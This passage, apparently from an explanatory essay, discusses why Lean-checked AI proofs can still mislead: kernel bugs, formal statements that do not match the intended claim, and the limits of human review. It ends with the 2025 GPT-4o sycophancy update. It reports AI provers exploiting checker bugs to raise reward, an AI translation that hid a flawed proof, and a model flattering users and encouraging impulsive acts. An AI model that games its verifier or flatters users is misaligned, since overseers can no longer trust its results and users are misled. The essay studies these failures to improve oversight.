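| Comparator, which builds the proof in isolation and compares its statement with a trusted copy | Code that changes what the statement means or attacks the user's computer |

Even Comparator rests on five assumptions: Lean's logic is sound, Comparator itself works, its isolation is secure, no bug affects every checker in use, and the person who wrote the trusted statement made no mistake.

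### Bugs in the checker

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that passed two proof checkers. (The conjecture says that if you keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding one, you always reach 1.) Leo de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026) reports that the disproof passed Lean's kernel because the kernel skipped a check. It also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language. nanoda did make the check that the kernel skipped, but the disproof contained an expression hidden where an unrelated bug made nanoda wrongly accept it.

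To fool two verifiers, a prover needs a certificate that both wrongly accept. Implementing the verifiers separately keeps the set of such certificates small. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developers had ported that part of the kernel's code. Adding it would not have helped catch the bug, just as adding a juror who shares the others' misconception would not help correct it.

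A software bug is easier to correct than a person's persistent misconception, though. Three days after the disproof appeared, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour. The fix corrects the mistake for everyone who updates, and they can recheck old proofs with the new kernel with little effort.

On July 22, six days before that fix, Lean's developers released a fix for another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), that bug did not affect Comparator. The two cases show that AI can help people search a verifier for errors, but not how many errors remain.

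A prover can also exploit a bug without anyone intending it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in one tactic that let Lean report success for a theorem the kernel had never properly checked. At least three published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI trained to write Lean proofs, relied on this bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect provers trained by reinforcement learning to exploit any loophole that raises their reward, much as the provers in the previous section exploited their judges.

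### Proofs of the wrong statement

The kernel checks a formal statement $x$, but people want to know whether an informal claim $X$ is true. If $X$ is false and people accept it because of a Lean proof, either the checker has accepted a false $x$, or $x$ is true but doesn't imply $X$. For a false $X$, therefore,

$$\Pr[\text{people accept } X] \le \Pr[\text{checker accepts a false } x] + \Pr[\text{people miss a mismatch between } x \text{ and } X].$$

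Lean makes the first term very small. The second is a human error rate, and nothing in the kernel reduces it.

Some mismatches are harmless. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, writes Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \ge 3$. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false and has no valid proof. Someone who tries to prove it will probably discover the mistake.

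Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number from 4 up is the sum of two primes. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) gives a deliberately misleading Lean version, which in effect requires only primes $p$ and $q$ with $p + q - n = 0$. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so $3 + 3 - 20 = 0$, and the primes 3 and 3 work for every even $n$ from 6 up. All six kernel checks in an online version of Comparator correctly accepted the proof, because the formal statement is true.

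Similar faults occur by accident. One statement in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems for testing AI provers, described $N$ as the smallest period of a sequence by requiring that no smaller number be a period. But Lean counts zero as a period of every sequence, so no positive $N$ could meet this condition. Anything follows from an impossible condition, so a prover could solve the problem without doing any combinatorics.

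Ammanamanchi and colleagues found this example while auditing five such problem sets and their later versions, about 10,000 problems in all. Their automated checks raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, they could also show mechanically that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample. These figures don't give an error rate, because many versions repeat the same problems and the checks can't determine what a problem's author meant.

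Aristotle, an AI prover built by the company Harmonic, proved a weaker version of Erdős Problem 124, one of the many questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The proof was valid, but the problem it solved wasn't the intended one, so a better kernel wouldn't have helped.

*LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that only 6.5% of 200 AI-written candidate solutions to Erdős problems were "meaningfully correct" when Google DeepMind had them assessed, and argues that Lean proofs close this gap. Lean proofs rule out invalid arguments, but a valid solution to a misread problem would still pass.

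Comparator stops a prover from writing its own misleading statement, because a person has to supply the trusted copy of the statement. But if that copy contains a mistake, the prover can exploit it every time, like any other repeatable error.

### How much people still have to read

Having people check the statement instead of the proof can save an enormous amount of reading. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, its AI wrote 13 million lines of Lean code, while the theorem itself fits on one line. The Xena post describes an attempt to check the code that ran out of memory and had to be moved to a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

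Other statements are much longer once their definitions are included. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups (the algebraic form of symmetries). The AI company Axiom has proved it in Lean, but the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, which are the exceptional entries in the list. He or she considers the proof's success by far the best evidence that the statement is right.

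That evidence is stronger against some mistakes than others. If the code defined one of the listed groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, which would make the theorem false and impossible to prove. But if the code defined "simple group" too narrowly, the theorem would be easier to prove, and the proof would still succeed.

People can use AI to look for mistakes of this second kind. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open problems stated in Lean, regularly runs AI provers on its statements and revises any that turn out to be wrong. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) instructs an AI auditor to compare each statement with the original paper, and welcomes any unexpectedly simple proof or disproof as a sign of error. In these cases, the prover helps the judge by exposing the judge's mistakes. This method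 works best when a mistake makes a problem much easier, and may miss a statement that is wrong but just as hard as the intended one.

*OEIS Open* (2026) uses conjectures about integer sequences partly because they need only elementary operations, which leaves fewer definitions to get wrong.

Readers also need to check which result the Lean code proves. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and according to Xena, 290 of the results came with Lean code. In about 38 of those (13%), the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

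Some specialists expect a serious failure soon. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* announces a wager that within a year someone will publish a flawed AI-generated proof of a significant result, and that the proof will pass Comparator and take experts at least 48 hours to expose.

### Checking the Aaronson-Ambainis theorem

A November 2026 proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008, shows how people and Lean can divide the work. The conjecture concerns polynomials of degree $d$ whose inputs are bits and whose values lie between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the squared change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, averaged over all inputs. The conjecture is that some bit always has influence at least a fixed power of $v/d$, where $v$ is the polynomial's variance. It implies that on most inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no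 question with exponentially fewer reads of the input than an ordinary computer.

A research system at the company Physical Superintelligence (PSI), running an unreleased Anthropic model, found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof. Swayne (2026) notes in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that PSI formalised both its main theorem and the original conjecture. Readers can therefore compare the Lean version directly with what Aaronson and Ambainis asked.

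That comparison involves few definitions, but it still needs care because the power of $v/d$ has to be the same for every polynomial. If a formal statement put "for every polynomial" before "there is a power", each polynomial could have its own power, and a famous open problem would become almost trivial. Any polynomial that isn't constant has a bit with some influence, and since $v/d$ is less than one, a high enough power of $v/d$ will be smaller than that influence.

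Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein retracted an earlier proof of the conjecture after Paata Ivanishvili found an apparently fatal flaw in one lemma, according to Aaronson's *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*. Lean's kernel would catch such a flaw, because an invalid lemma has no valid proof term.

Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says he hasn't yet understood the new proof but believes it because it has a Lean certificate and human experts have gone through it. Four of those experts, including Li-Yang Tan of Stanford, wrote a separate exposition for other researchers. People can accept a correct formal statement and still misunderstand its consequences. Aaronson had to correct a widely shared claim that the theorem had ended the dream of quantum supremacy, when in fact it doesn't affect the best-known quantum speedups, including Shor's algorithm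 for factoring numbers.

People did similar work after Aristotle solved Erdős Problem 728 in January 2026. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) rewrites Aristotle's Lean proof in ordinary mathematical prose. The kernel can't check whether a theorem is new, so a volunteer searched for earlier solutions, and found none.

When an AI supplies both a written proof and a Lean proof, the written one can be wrong even if Lean accepts the other. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. The proof used the wrong factorisation, $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. When asked to translate it into Lean, the model found the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation could have concluded that the original proof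 was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found larger discrepancies between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. One estimate in the written paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five, so it is weaker. The main theorem is proved either way, and they don't say that the written proof is wrong. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the stronger estimate can't rely on Lean for it and has to read the written argument, subject to the habits and shortcuts that experiments have found in expert readers.

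### Tasks with no formal statement

In mathematics, people can usually state a problem formally even when nobody knows how to solve it. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of open problems, requires only that someone can state each conjecture formally. This is sometimes possible in software too. Slides by Lean (2026) present a theorem that if you compress any data with a particular program and then decompress the result, you get the original back. This is a strong guarantee against corrupted files, but it doesn't guarantee that the compressed file is smaller. A program that stored the data unchanged in the right format would also satisfy the theorem.

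Many tasks in AI oversight lack even an incomplete target of this kind. Nobody has a formal definition of a clear methodological flaw in a study, or of strong evidence that a model isn't scheming. Lean could check the statistics in a safety assessment, but people would still have to decide whether the assumptions behind them hold. The quality of a chatbot's reply to a personal question is also hard to define formally, so developers use substitutes such as users' ratings.

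### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The company trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse.

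A user's thumbs-up is reliable evidence that the user liked a reply, but much weaker evidence that the reply was accurate or good for them. Suppose users approve of 80% of replies that agree with them and 60% of replies that correct them. A model that switches from correcting to agreeing in one out of ten conversations will raise its approval rate by two percentage points, even if every correction was justified.

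OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem for different reasons.

- Its standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. The trial relied on measures such as thumbs ratings, preferences between replies and usage patterns.
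- Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Sycophancy wasn't among the things they had been told to look for, and some were more concerned about changes in tone.

The user trial wasn't an independent check on the training, because both used ratings from people who tend to like agreement. Expert testers had doubts about the model, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. The doubts turned out to be justified, and OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision.

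The case shows that a model can pass several rounds of review and still be sycophantic in a public product. We can't infer from the known cases how common this is. OpenAI gave no figure for the share of sycophantic replies, and although this failure was obvious enough for the company to notice within days, a smaller shift towards agreement might have gone unnoticed.

The cause is also uncertain. The update combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the model's data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed one change at a time. The controlled training studies are better evidence about causes, because researchers can hold the questions fixed and vary the reward.

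OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to moderate it, then spent about 24 hours restoring the earlier version. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to block releases over problems such as deception or unreliability even when user trials look good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to let some volunteers try models before release. OpenAI had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

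Giving expert testers the power to stop a release is probably the most useful of these changes, because it adds a check that doesn't depend on users' approval. Measuring long-term satisfaction should penalise flattery that people come to regret, but users who never discover that the advice they got was wrong may remain satisfied with it.
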